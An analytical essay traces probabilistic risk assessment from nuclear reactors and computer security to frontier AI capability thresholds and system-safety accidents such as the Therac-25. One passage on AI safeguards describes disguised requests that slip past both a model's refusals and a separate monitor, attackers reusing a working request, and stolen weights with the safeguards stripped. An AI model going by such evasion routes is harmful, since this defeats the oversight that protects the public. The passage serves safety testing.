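The team's main estimate was that a given reactor would have a complete core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. With 100 reactors running, that is one meltdown every 200 years on average. The team expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none outside the plant. It estimated the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors quickly killing 1,000 people or more at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Such comparisons raised the question of how much risk the public should tolerate, which the engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to answer in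 1969.

The team had limited data, so its results were uncertain. The executive summary still presented the low probabilities confidently, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later judged that this hid the uncertainty. Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the Commission set up an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. His group concluded in September 1978 that the uncertainties in the accident probabilities were "greatly understated".

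This criticism mattered because the uncertainty around an estimate can change a decision even when the central estimate stays the same. If the true figure could be five times higher or lower than 1 in 20,000, then at the pessimistic end 100 reactors would have a meltdown every 40 years. If it could be 30 times higher or lower, they would have one about every seven years. A government might well license reactors in the first case and refuse in the second.

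The Lewis group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it approved of the general method. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary but kept using the technique, now called probabilistic risk assessment. The Commission's own account, *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), credits the study in its subtitle with introducing risk assessment to reactor regulation. Rasmussen later pointed out that another federal study, NUREG-1150, had found a similar likelihood of meltdown. That gives his figure some support, but two calculations of the same type can share the same omissions.

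### Annual loss in computing

People responsible for computer security wanted numbers too. Ware's task force had found the level of risk in a computer system hard to measure. Rein Turn and Norman Shapiro of RAND wrote formulas for it but lacked the data to use them, according to Boise State's *Module 1*, a textbook chapter. In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards co-sponsored a workshop at which a group including Turn and Robert Courtney, an engineer at IBM, proposed a simpler method that drew on Courtney's work. It covered six risks: the accidental or deliberate destruction, disclosure or modification of data. An organisation would estimate the probability and cost of each, then calculate an expected loss per year.

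Risk analysis became central to the protection of federal computers after Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974. In *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment*, Reed (1977) of the National Bureau of Standards adapted Courtney's method for government use. The Office of Management and Budget made risk analysis compulsory for federal agencies in July 1978. A year later, the Bureau published its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), usually called FIPS 65. Agencies could choose another method, because the Bureau thought the subject too immature for a fixed standard.

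The Bureau credited Courtney and a federal task group, and did not mention missile or reactor engineers. Without other evidence of a link, the resemblance to the Minuteman work is an analogy drawn later. Both approaches involved multiplying a probability by another quantity, which for Courtney was money.

Under FIPS 65, a team of people from computer operations, programming, auditing and physical security goes through the organisation's data files. For each file, the team asks what could go wrong, what it would cost and how often it would happen. The Bureau wanted only rough answers, to the nearest factor of ten. An impact of $10 has the index *i* = 1, an impact of $100 has *i* = 2, and so on up to $100 million at *i* = 8. The frequency index *f* runs from 1, for once in 300 years, to 8, for 100 times a day. The annual loss exposure is then:

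ALE = 10^(*f* + *i* − 3) / 3

The 3 is in the denominator because *f* = 3 means once in three years. Each step up in *f* makes the event about ten times as frequent.

In one of the Bureau's examples, employees know that they can change the address on a cheque in a payment system without anyone noticing, and one of them may eventually divert cheques and cash them. The Bureau put the frequency between once in 30 years and once in ten days. If one or two hundred people know of the weakness, it suggested once in three years, or *f* = 3. If each theft costs $100,000, or *i* = 5, the formula gives 10⁵/3, about $33,000 a year, which the Bureau's table rounds to $30,000. If nearly a thousand people know, or if managers tolerate some dishonesty, the Bureau recommended once in 100 days, or *f* = 4, which raises the exposure to about $333,000 a year.

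The tenfold difference comes from a guess about how people will behave. Boeing had excluded human intervention, but the Bureau estimated how often theft would occur, as one might for the failure of a worn part. The guideline advised teams to leave individual employees' honesty out of the analysis, because nobody can know what pressures a person is under, and to consider it later when choosing safeguards.

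Managers could use the results to compare safeguards. In another of the Bureau's examples, one measure costs $10,000 a year and saves $24,000 after its cost. A second measure costs $17,000 and saves $25,000, so an agency that chose it would spend $7,000 more for an extra $1,000. An agency can make this kind of decision with imprecise estimates of loss, as long as the errors in the two estimates are smaller than the difference between them. With estimates good only to a factor of ten, it could not reliably tell these two measures apart.

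Reed expected some readers to find it callous to put a price on human suffering, and replied that the courts already did so. The method also spread to private companies. EDP Analyzer (1980), a trade newsletter, reported that Citibank's auditors had written standard procedures for risk analysis, which the bank used worldwide. But these procedures covered all business risks, not only those of computing.

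### The dispute over the numbers

The Navy commissioned SDC to compare risk assessment methods so that it could decide which to use. Morse (1980), in *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies*, examined five, including FIPS 65, an Air Force programme and a method that SDC itself had written for the Navy. He found the basic formula in FIPS 65 reasonable, but a team had to estimate the frequency and cost of every threat to every file, in up to four ways, with almost no guidance. As a result, two competent teams might produce very different totals for the same computer centre.

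Morse also thought it odd that FIPS 65 told teams to ignore existing safeguards at first. A team had to estimate how often intruders would enter a computer room if it had no guards or locks, although nobody had ever run the room that way. Some losses, such as the disclosure of a military secret, had no obvious price. In such cases, SDC's method let the Navy leave out the dollar value and report only how often an attack would succeed, so that a commander could judge whether that was acceptable. Morse had an interest in recommending his employer's product, but the pricing problem was real.

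The Air Force tried to reduce inconsistency with detailed procedures. Its programme had forms for every category of asset, a formula for valuing a data file from its contents, and ready-made frequencies for earthquakes and storms. Two officers who followed it would probably get similar results, though not necessarily correct ones. Morse noted that the threats listed in the forms did not include technical attacks, such as breaking into the operating system.

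In *Measuring Risk*, Slayton (2015) studied the debate over risk analysis in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. Regulators valued risk analysis because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency, but practitioners doubted the figure it produced. Slayton concludes that the figure was not an accurate measure of risk, and that the analysis was most valuable for what an organisation could learn about itself while doing it. But learning was difficult, and many organisations were tempted to fill in the forms without learning anything.

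An example in FIPS 65 illustrates her point. An invented federal agency kept its budget and planning files online throughout the working day, which exposed it to losses of several million dollars. When the risk team asked why, it found that senior managers rarely used the files and could easily wait 20 or 30 minutes for them. The agency could remove most of the exposure at almost no cost by taking the files offline between uses. The team could find this remedy without an accurate loss figure, because filling in the form prompted it to ask the managers a question that nobody had asked before. A computer program that filled in the form automatically would have produced the figure without finding the remedy.

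The form still had to contain figures, because a manager who sees an exposure of several million dollars is more likely to act than one who hears that a file is "vulnerable". The arithmetic can still be useful, but Slayton's conclusion is a reason not to use the total as proof that a system is safe, as some officials had hoped to do with the *Reactor Safety Study*.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

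*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) defines risk as uncertainty about undesirable events and their consequences. A qualitative analysis produces a judgement of how serious the risk is, while a quantitative analysis produces a probability. A capability threshold provides at most one input to a quantitative analysis.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) say they took their method from nuclear power and aerospace, so in this case the link from the *Reactor Safety Study* to AI is documented. An assessor using the method starts with a model's abilities, traces how they could cause harm, and then estimates the likelihood and severity of that harm.

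Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how criminals and other attackers might use AI. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models acting as experts based these estimates on scores from standard hacking tests. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to show how uncertain the result was.

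The core of such a model is close to Courtney's multiplication. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to three and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected loss rises to $28.8 million. But if each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16, far more than the nearly threefold increase from AI in this example.

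Boeing could narrow its ranges with failure rates for individual parts, and Rasmussen's team had data on components but none on large meltdowns. For AI misuse, the nearest equivalent is the record of past cyberattacks, from which analysts can estimate how often attackers succeeded and what the attacks cost, though most of those attackers had weaker AI or none. For a harm that has never happened, such as a biological attack planned with the help of a model, analysts have to rely on expert judgement, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1957. Developers also replace their models within months, so a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, whereas Boeing could treat a relay's failure rate as constant for ten years.

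Tests of safeguards can provide better data. Suppose a developer's model wrongly answers 2 per cent of dangerous requests, and a separate monitor misses 5 per cent of the dangerous answers. Multiplying the two gives one failure in 1,000 dangerous requests, the same rate as for the false command and the safety switch. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a disguised request might get past both. The developer can check by running the same requests against both safeguards together and counting how often both fail. The count would reveal shared weaknesses among the tested requests, but not the rate of failure in use, because an attacker who finds one request that works can send it repeatedly.

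## Acceptable risk and who sets the limit

A developer who finds that one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both safeguards still has to decide whether that rate is low enough to release the model. More testing can make the estimate more accurate, but accepting the risk also means deciding whom to expose to harm and for whose benefit.

American nuclear regulators made such decisions for about 30 years without an official figure. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress asked for "adequate protection" of the public and left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to work out what that meant. The AEC told Congress in 1956 that reactor safety depended partly on reducing the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),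 the AEC had no means of calculating that probability. Its staff instead made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and used these to set an upper bound on the harm.

### Starr's evidence from everyday life

Chauncey Starr thought the public had already shown through its behaviour how much risk it would accept. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and on commercial reactors before becoming dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he argued that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its costs by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should reveal the balance. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*, he calculated the deaths per person per hour of exposure and the average yearly benefit per person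 for each activity.

Starr noted three patterns. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose them, as skiers do, than when others imposed them. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

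Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and could not confirm the cubic rule. Part of Starr's evidence was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But most of a miner's wage is for the work itself, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, the relation between risk and extra pay became a straight line. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8, meaning that people accepted about 3.5 times the risk for twice the benefit. For involuntary activities, it was about the sixth power, or 64 times the risk for twice the benefit, but this curve was based on three points. The two curves also crossed, so the data did not support a fixed ratio of 1,000. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had properly qualified his results, and blamed readers who treated the results as laws of behaviour.

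Starr also applied his approach to nuclear power. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg described the calculation in a Washington Post column, *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970). Conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt station, which Starr took as a toll that society had accepted. He supposed that a nuclear catastrophe would cause ten fatal cancers in a population of a million. A nuclear station could therefore have a catastrophe every two and a half years without exceeding the accepted toll. The financial limit was stricter, because the owners would need the station to last at least 30 years to recover their money.

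Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. With 500, the same standard would allow one catastrophe in 125 years. The calculation also left out injuries to unborn children and genetic mutations.

Twelve years later, Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the electricity industry, and proposed explicit limits in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981). He set the upper bound at 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, which he considered equivalent to the risks people normally accept in daily life. Designers would aim for a much lower figure, and the gap would allow for errors in their estimates.

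The abstract of Starr's article gives the lower figure as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million, and 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) and the NRC's history both repeat the mismatch. Starr almost certainly meant 10⁻⁸, because he described his target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, and if those kill roughly one person in a million each year, a hundredth of that is 10⁻⁸. Solomon and Nelson also gave his goal as 10⁻⁸ in the RAND study *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1982), and noted that it was 10,000 times lower than his upper limit. They thought so wide a gap might cancel the benefit of having a number.

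### Dread, consent and fairness

Critics of Starr's approach argued that people do not judge a risk by the number of deaths alone. Lederberg's column contains an early version of this argument. He wrote that he could reduce his risk of electrocution by paying for safe wiring and taking care with appliances, but he could not buy protection from a reactor and was not sure where he could emigrate to escape one. Even if the death rates were equal, the two risks would not be equally acceptable to him, because he had a choice about only one.

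In surveys in the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that members of the public rated nuclear power among the greatest risks even though they expected it to kill few people in an average year. Respondents also cared about things that an average leaves out, and they dreaded a rare catastrophe that they could not control. Their high rating did not necessarily mean that they were wrong about the deaths, though an engineer might call it an error.

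In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, tried to include some of this in the calculation. It proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. One accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents with one death each would still count as 1,000. Solomon and Nelson opposed such weighting, arguing that it would count an accident's indirect harms twice if the analyst had already counted them properly.

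Fairness is harder to put into a formula. People near a plant bear most of the danger, while its electricity goes to a whole region. Starr therefore proposed that operators compensate the local population and treat the payments as a running cost. The payments make the exchange fairer, but residents who cannot refuse the exchange have not consented to it.

### Three ways of writing down a limit

Engineers need a rule they can apply to one hazard at a time. In the United States, the military rule is MIL-STD-882, a Department of Defense standard that dates from 1969. As Khlaaf and Myers West note, its aim is to eliminate hazards where possible and to minimise the risk from the rest. Under the 2012 edition, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the worst credible accident and by its probability over the life of the equipment, then look up the combination in a matrix:

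| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The result determines who must accept the risk and take responsibility for it. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one must be accepted by the senior acquisition official of the armed service. The categories are coarse. "Remote" runs from one chance in a thousand down to one in a million, and "catastrophic" covers an accident that kills one person as well as one that kills hundreds.

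British law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth, a test that goes back to a 1949 court judgment about a death in a coal mine. There is also an upper limit, which Water Power Magazine's *Table 3*, a comparison of regulators' criteria, gives as 10⁻⁴ deaths a year for large industrial plants.

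Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there, which is already below the limit. A new alarm would halve that risk for 30 years, preventing 0.75 deaths on average. If the regulator values a prevented death at £2 million, the alarm is worth £1.5 million. The operator would have to install the alarm if it cost £2 million, which is only slightly more than it is worth, but could refuse if it cost £50 million.

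The NRC considered a similar rule in its draft goals of 1982, which called for risks to society "as low as reasonably achievable". In 1983 it dropped the phrase and told its staff to stop weighing costs against benefits once a plant met all the numerical objectives.

The third method specifies how reliable a protective device has to be. Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) come from an international standard for electronic safety systems. Khlaaf and Myers West give these figures:

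| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A reaction vessel that overheats once in five years, and bursts unless an automatic valve lets in cooling water, would burst every five years if the valve never worked. If the most that anyone will tolerate is one burst in 10,000 years, the valve system has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may fail at most once in 2,000 demands (0.05 per cent), which puts it in SIL 3. Khlaaf and Myers West present these levels as an example of risk thresholds, but the threshold here is one burst in 10,000 years, and somebody has to choose that figure before an engineer can derive the SIL.

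### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers have mostly built their rules around what a model can do. OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical" in areas such as cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

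On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, then unreleased. It tightened security around the model, monitored its use for risky actions, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the first model to reach the threshold.

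The rating describes what the model can do with suitable tools and access, as the security company Socket explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The evidence for it consists of test scores. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39 per cent of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

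An estimate of risk depends on test scores, but also on who would misuse the model and how well its safeguards hold. Risk can therefore change independently of ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is more capable of cyberattacks but let through about a fifth as many of these requests. Whether it is more dangerous in use depends on how much more harm each successful request can do. If a thief copied Astra's weights and removed the safeguards, the risk would rise sharply, but its rating would still be Critical.

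A risk threshold for the same model might be a maximum expected annual loss from cyberattacks, or a maximum probability of an attack that cuts off a city's electricity, but OpenAI's definition of Critical contains neither.

### The argument that developers have taken over the decision

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, regard this as a transfer of power. They argue that a safety claim is meaningful only relative to a level of risk that society has accepted. For older dangerous technologies, they say, elected representatives, regulators and experts settled that level through broad democratic deliberation, even during the Cold War. They take the principle from Starr, who wrote in the 1970s that a technical expert's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He considered letting experts decide how much risk to accept a mark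 of an autocratic society.

Khlaaf and Myers West then argue that governments and international bodies have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, so companies and AI safety organisations have set their own limits. They think that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative threats to human existence has distorted these limits. They object to company commitments that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because the companies give no probability and do not define the catastrophe.

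They conclude that the word "safety" no longer conveys what it used to. A military procurement officer expects a "safe" system to have met a defined threshold for a particular use. If a developer calls a model "safe" because it has passed general tests of ability, the officer may approve a system that has met no such threshold.

The historical premise is only partly right, because experts, many of them from the industry, had proposed the numerical goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. The process began in May 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, when the Advisory Committee recommended that the NRC consider such goals. The Committee published a trial set in 1980. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed another, as did two authors at General Atomic, a reactor company. Despite his view of the expert's role, Starr also proposed limits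 while working for the electricity industry's research institute.

The NRC then held two workshops in 1981, with participants from public interest groups and universities as well as companies. It published draft goals for public comment in February 1982, revised them, tested them from 1983 and adopted a final version in August 1986. Under the final version, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of it, with a similar rule for cancer among people within ten miles. Accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. This limit on early deaths is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound for all deaths.

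Appointed commissioners approved the goals under authority from Congress, which did not choose the numbers itself. The goals were not binding limits. The NRC stated that they did not replace its regulations and could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. Experts had not reached a consensus on the numbers. Solomon and Nelson reviewed about 90 proposed criteria and found that authors with equally plausible reasons often differed by factors of ten or more. The proposed limits on core damage ranged from 5 in 10 million to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year, and Solomon and Nelson called the choice "highly subjective".

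The nuclear history therefore supports only a narrower version of the premise that the public set a threshold and engineers obeyed it. The NRC didn't own the reactors or profit from them, had to publish its reasoning and answer comments, and had the legal power to refuse a licence. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra might meet it, and chose the safeguards. Outside evaluators such as Irregular can test the model, but testing it does not give them a say in how much risk is acceptable.

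OpenAI argues that its thresholds let a company plan ahead. It published the framework well before its models came near these levels, as a way to recognise progress and prepare a response. Another advantage is that a company can test a model's abilities before anyone has used it, when there are no accident records to count. A company can also act before it has proof that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

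The nuclear record supports the developers on two points. The draft goals of 1982 included a limit on core meltdowns, one per 10,000 years of reactor operation, because estimates of the harm that followed a meltdown were especially uncertain. Frontier developers have a similar reason to act on something they can measure earlier in the chain of events, although a capability threshold, unlike a meltdown limit, is not a frequency. The NRC also left sabotage out of its numerical goals in 1983 because it found "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". Most of what OpenAI fears from a model with Critical cyber abilities is deliberate misuse, so to meet a demand for a nuclear-style number, developers would have to quantify a kind of risk that the nuclear regulator declined to quantify.

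That difficulty explains why companies measure abilities, but it does not justify letting them decide alone what risk to accept. The NRC took seven years to agree on its goals, while OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to unveiling the model in 27 days. A public body could not hold workshops and take comments on each new model at that pace, but it could decide in advance what a developer has to demonstrate before releasing a model at the Critical level, and who has the power to block the release.

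## Accidents as failures of whole systems

A Safety Integrity Level limits how often a protective device may fail, so engineers who rely on one are assuming that accidents start when something breaks. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes an accident at an English chemical plant in which nothing broke. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. The computer had just added catalyst and was starting to increase the water flow when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As programmed, it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, which kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

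More reliable parts would have behaved the same way. The remedy was to have the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve, and finding it did not require knowing how often parts fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses the case to distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified, but safety depends on how all the parts, including the people, act together. The discipline built on this distinction, called system safety, came out of the American missile programmes.

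### Missiles without pilots

Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and pilots were blamed for most of the accidents. Many engineers in the aircraft industry thought blaming pilots was too simple and argued that designers had to design safety into aircraft, just as they did performance. C. O. Miller may have been the first to use the phrase "system safety", in a paper for a 1954 Flight Safety Foundation seminar.

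*Missile Safety* (Porch, 1962), a short RAND article, explained why the Air Force's safety methods for aircraft did not carry over to missiles. A skilled pilot can often make up for a faulty part and land the aircraft for repair. A missile has no pilot to correct a fault or be blamed for an accident, and it has to stand ready for long periods and then work perfectly the first time. Most missile accidents began with the ground equipment, which made up nearly 85 per cent of the operation. Some hazards came from combining things that were harmless separately. The Air Force had paved some launch sites with asphalt before it adopted liquid oxygen for burning the fuel. Spilled oxygen would combine with the oil in the asphalt to form a gel so explosive that the scuff of a shoe could set it off. Safety staff noticed the problem early enough that the Air Force had to replace only a few areas with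 concrete.

According to Leveson, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of entering service. The designers of one silo's elevator had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that a crew might need to lower it again. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. In another silo, oxygen had built up during a test, but managers continued against the safety engineer's advice, and a fire destroyed the missile. The repairs needed across the fleet would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the weapon and hurried Minuteman into service.

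Engineers called the older method "fly-fix-fly". They investigated each crash, corrected its cause and flew again. This still works well for airliners, whose designs change slowly. But the Air Force had to prevent even the first accident with a nuclear warhead. In 1962 it published its first specification for system safety, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. MIL-STD-882, which covered all the armed services, later replaced the Air Force specification. There is a documented link from missiles to spaceflight. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA based its own programme largely on the military ones and drew on many of the same engineers and companies.

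Minuteman's engineers also used fault trees, but Leveson stresses that system safety relies more on judgement than on calculation. Early in a project, designers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety. At that stage they can still remove a hazard altogether, but they rarely have figures to calculate with.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its history from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a cone-shaped filter spread and weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment.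 The main hazard was that the strong beam could come on without the target and filter in its path.

On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block a dangerous action) kept the beam off if the set-up was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL used a fault tree but excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

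AECL installed eleven machines, which gave six known overdoses:

| Date | Place | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the error he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | Blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault |
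| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Chronic ulcer, needing surgery | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused it |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysis; died five months later | Suggested an electrical problem in the hospital |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Brain injury; died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Burns; died in April | Found a second software error |

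In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and skipped through the remaining entries, all within about eight seconds. The software was setting the machine's magnets during that time, and a programming error kept it from registering the change. It kept the beam at X-ray strength, while another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position.

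The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of 202. The reading was low because the beam had been so intense that it overwhelmed the dose meter. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up. She could not see or hear him from outside the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

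AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found no fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they told him they knew of no other overdoses, but AECL had investigated the one at Hamilton. Four days after the machine returned to service, it burned a second patient. Hager and the operator then practised until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it occurred only when the operator typed fast. AECL wrote to hospitals advising them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not mention the defect or the danger.

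The second Yakima accident involved a different error. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and skipped the check when the counter was at zero. The counter went up by one on every pass through the program, but it could only hold numbers up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed a button when the counter was at zero, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

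The Therac-25 had faulty software, so its accidents are not a pure case of a system failing while every part worked. Leveson and Turner note that coding errors are unusual in computer-related accidents, which more often come from bad requirements, like those at the English plant. Their best evidence for a systems view is the Therac-20, which contained the same software error that led to the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, but its hardware circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

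After the Hamilton accident, but before the later ones, a consultant and the Canadian regulator both recommended a device to check the turntable independently of the computer. AECL improved the switches instead and announced that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yakima's physicist later wrote that this claim was one reason the staff had not suspected the machine in 1985. Hospitals had no legal duty to report injuries to the FDA, and clinics rarely heard about accidents at other clinics. AECL's final plan, of July 1987, included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

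### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better engineering could prevent accidents of this type in the most complicated systems. He developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In his theory, a system has **interactive complexity** if its parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or easily understand. It has **tight coupling** if one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He thought that adding backup devices could make a system less safe by making it more complex.

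Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers as examples. Staff in these organisations treat small anomalies as warnings and keep training. In a crisis, the people closest to the work are allowed to make decisions, even against the rules.

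In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. None had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. One involved a bomber patrol that the Air Force kept above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a precaution, so that the crew could report whether the base had survived if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, much as they would in a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

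*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) suggests that Sagan's cases could equally be evidence of the United States' good luck or of its effective defences. In an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Leveson favours the second explanation, crediting very conservative engineering with preventing false alarms in nuclear command systems from leading to a loss. This record is weak evidence for either explanation. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 in 100 a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without one would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent.

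Leveson and colleagues also object to how both schools classify systems. Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, and his ratings predict accidents poorly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous group, but he counted oil refineries, which have many accidents, as manufacturing, which he put in the safest group. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some ratings from the accident rates they were meant to explain. The high-reliability researchers made a similar mistake with air traffic control, which they took for a tightly coupled system that skilled staff kept safe. Its designers had deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. On this view, an accident is "normal" only for a particular design, and engineers can choose a different one.

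### Barriers, holes and control

Nuclear engineers used defence in depth, which places several independent barriers between a fault and the public. Radiation escapes only if something disturbs the reactor and both the shutdown system and the physical barriers fail. According to Leveson, engineers treated these failures as independent because the barriers worked on different physical principles, and so estimated that accidents were very unlikely. This assumption no longer held when plants began to replace physical devices with software, which slowed the adoption of computers.

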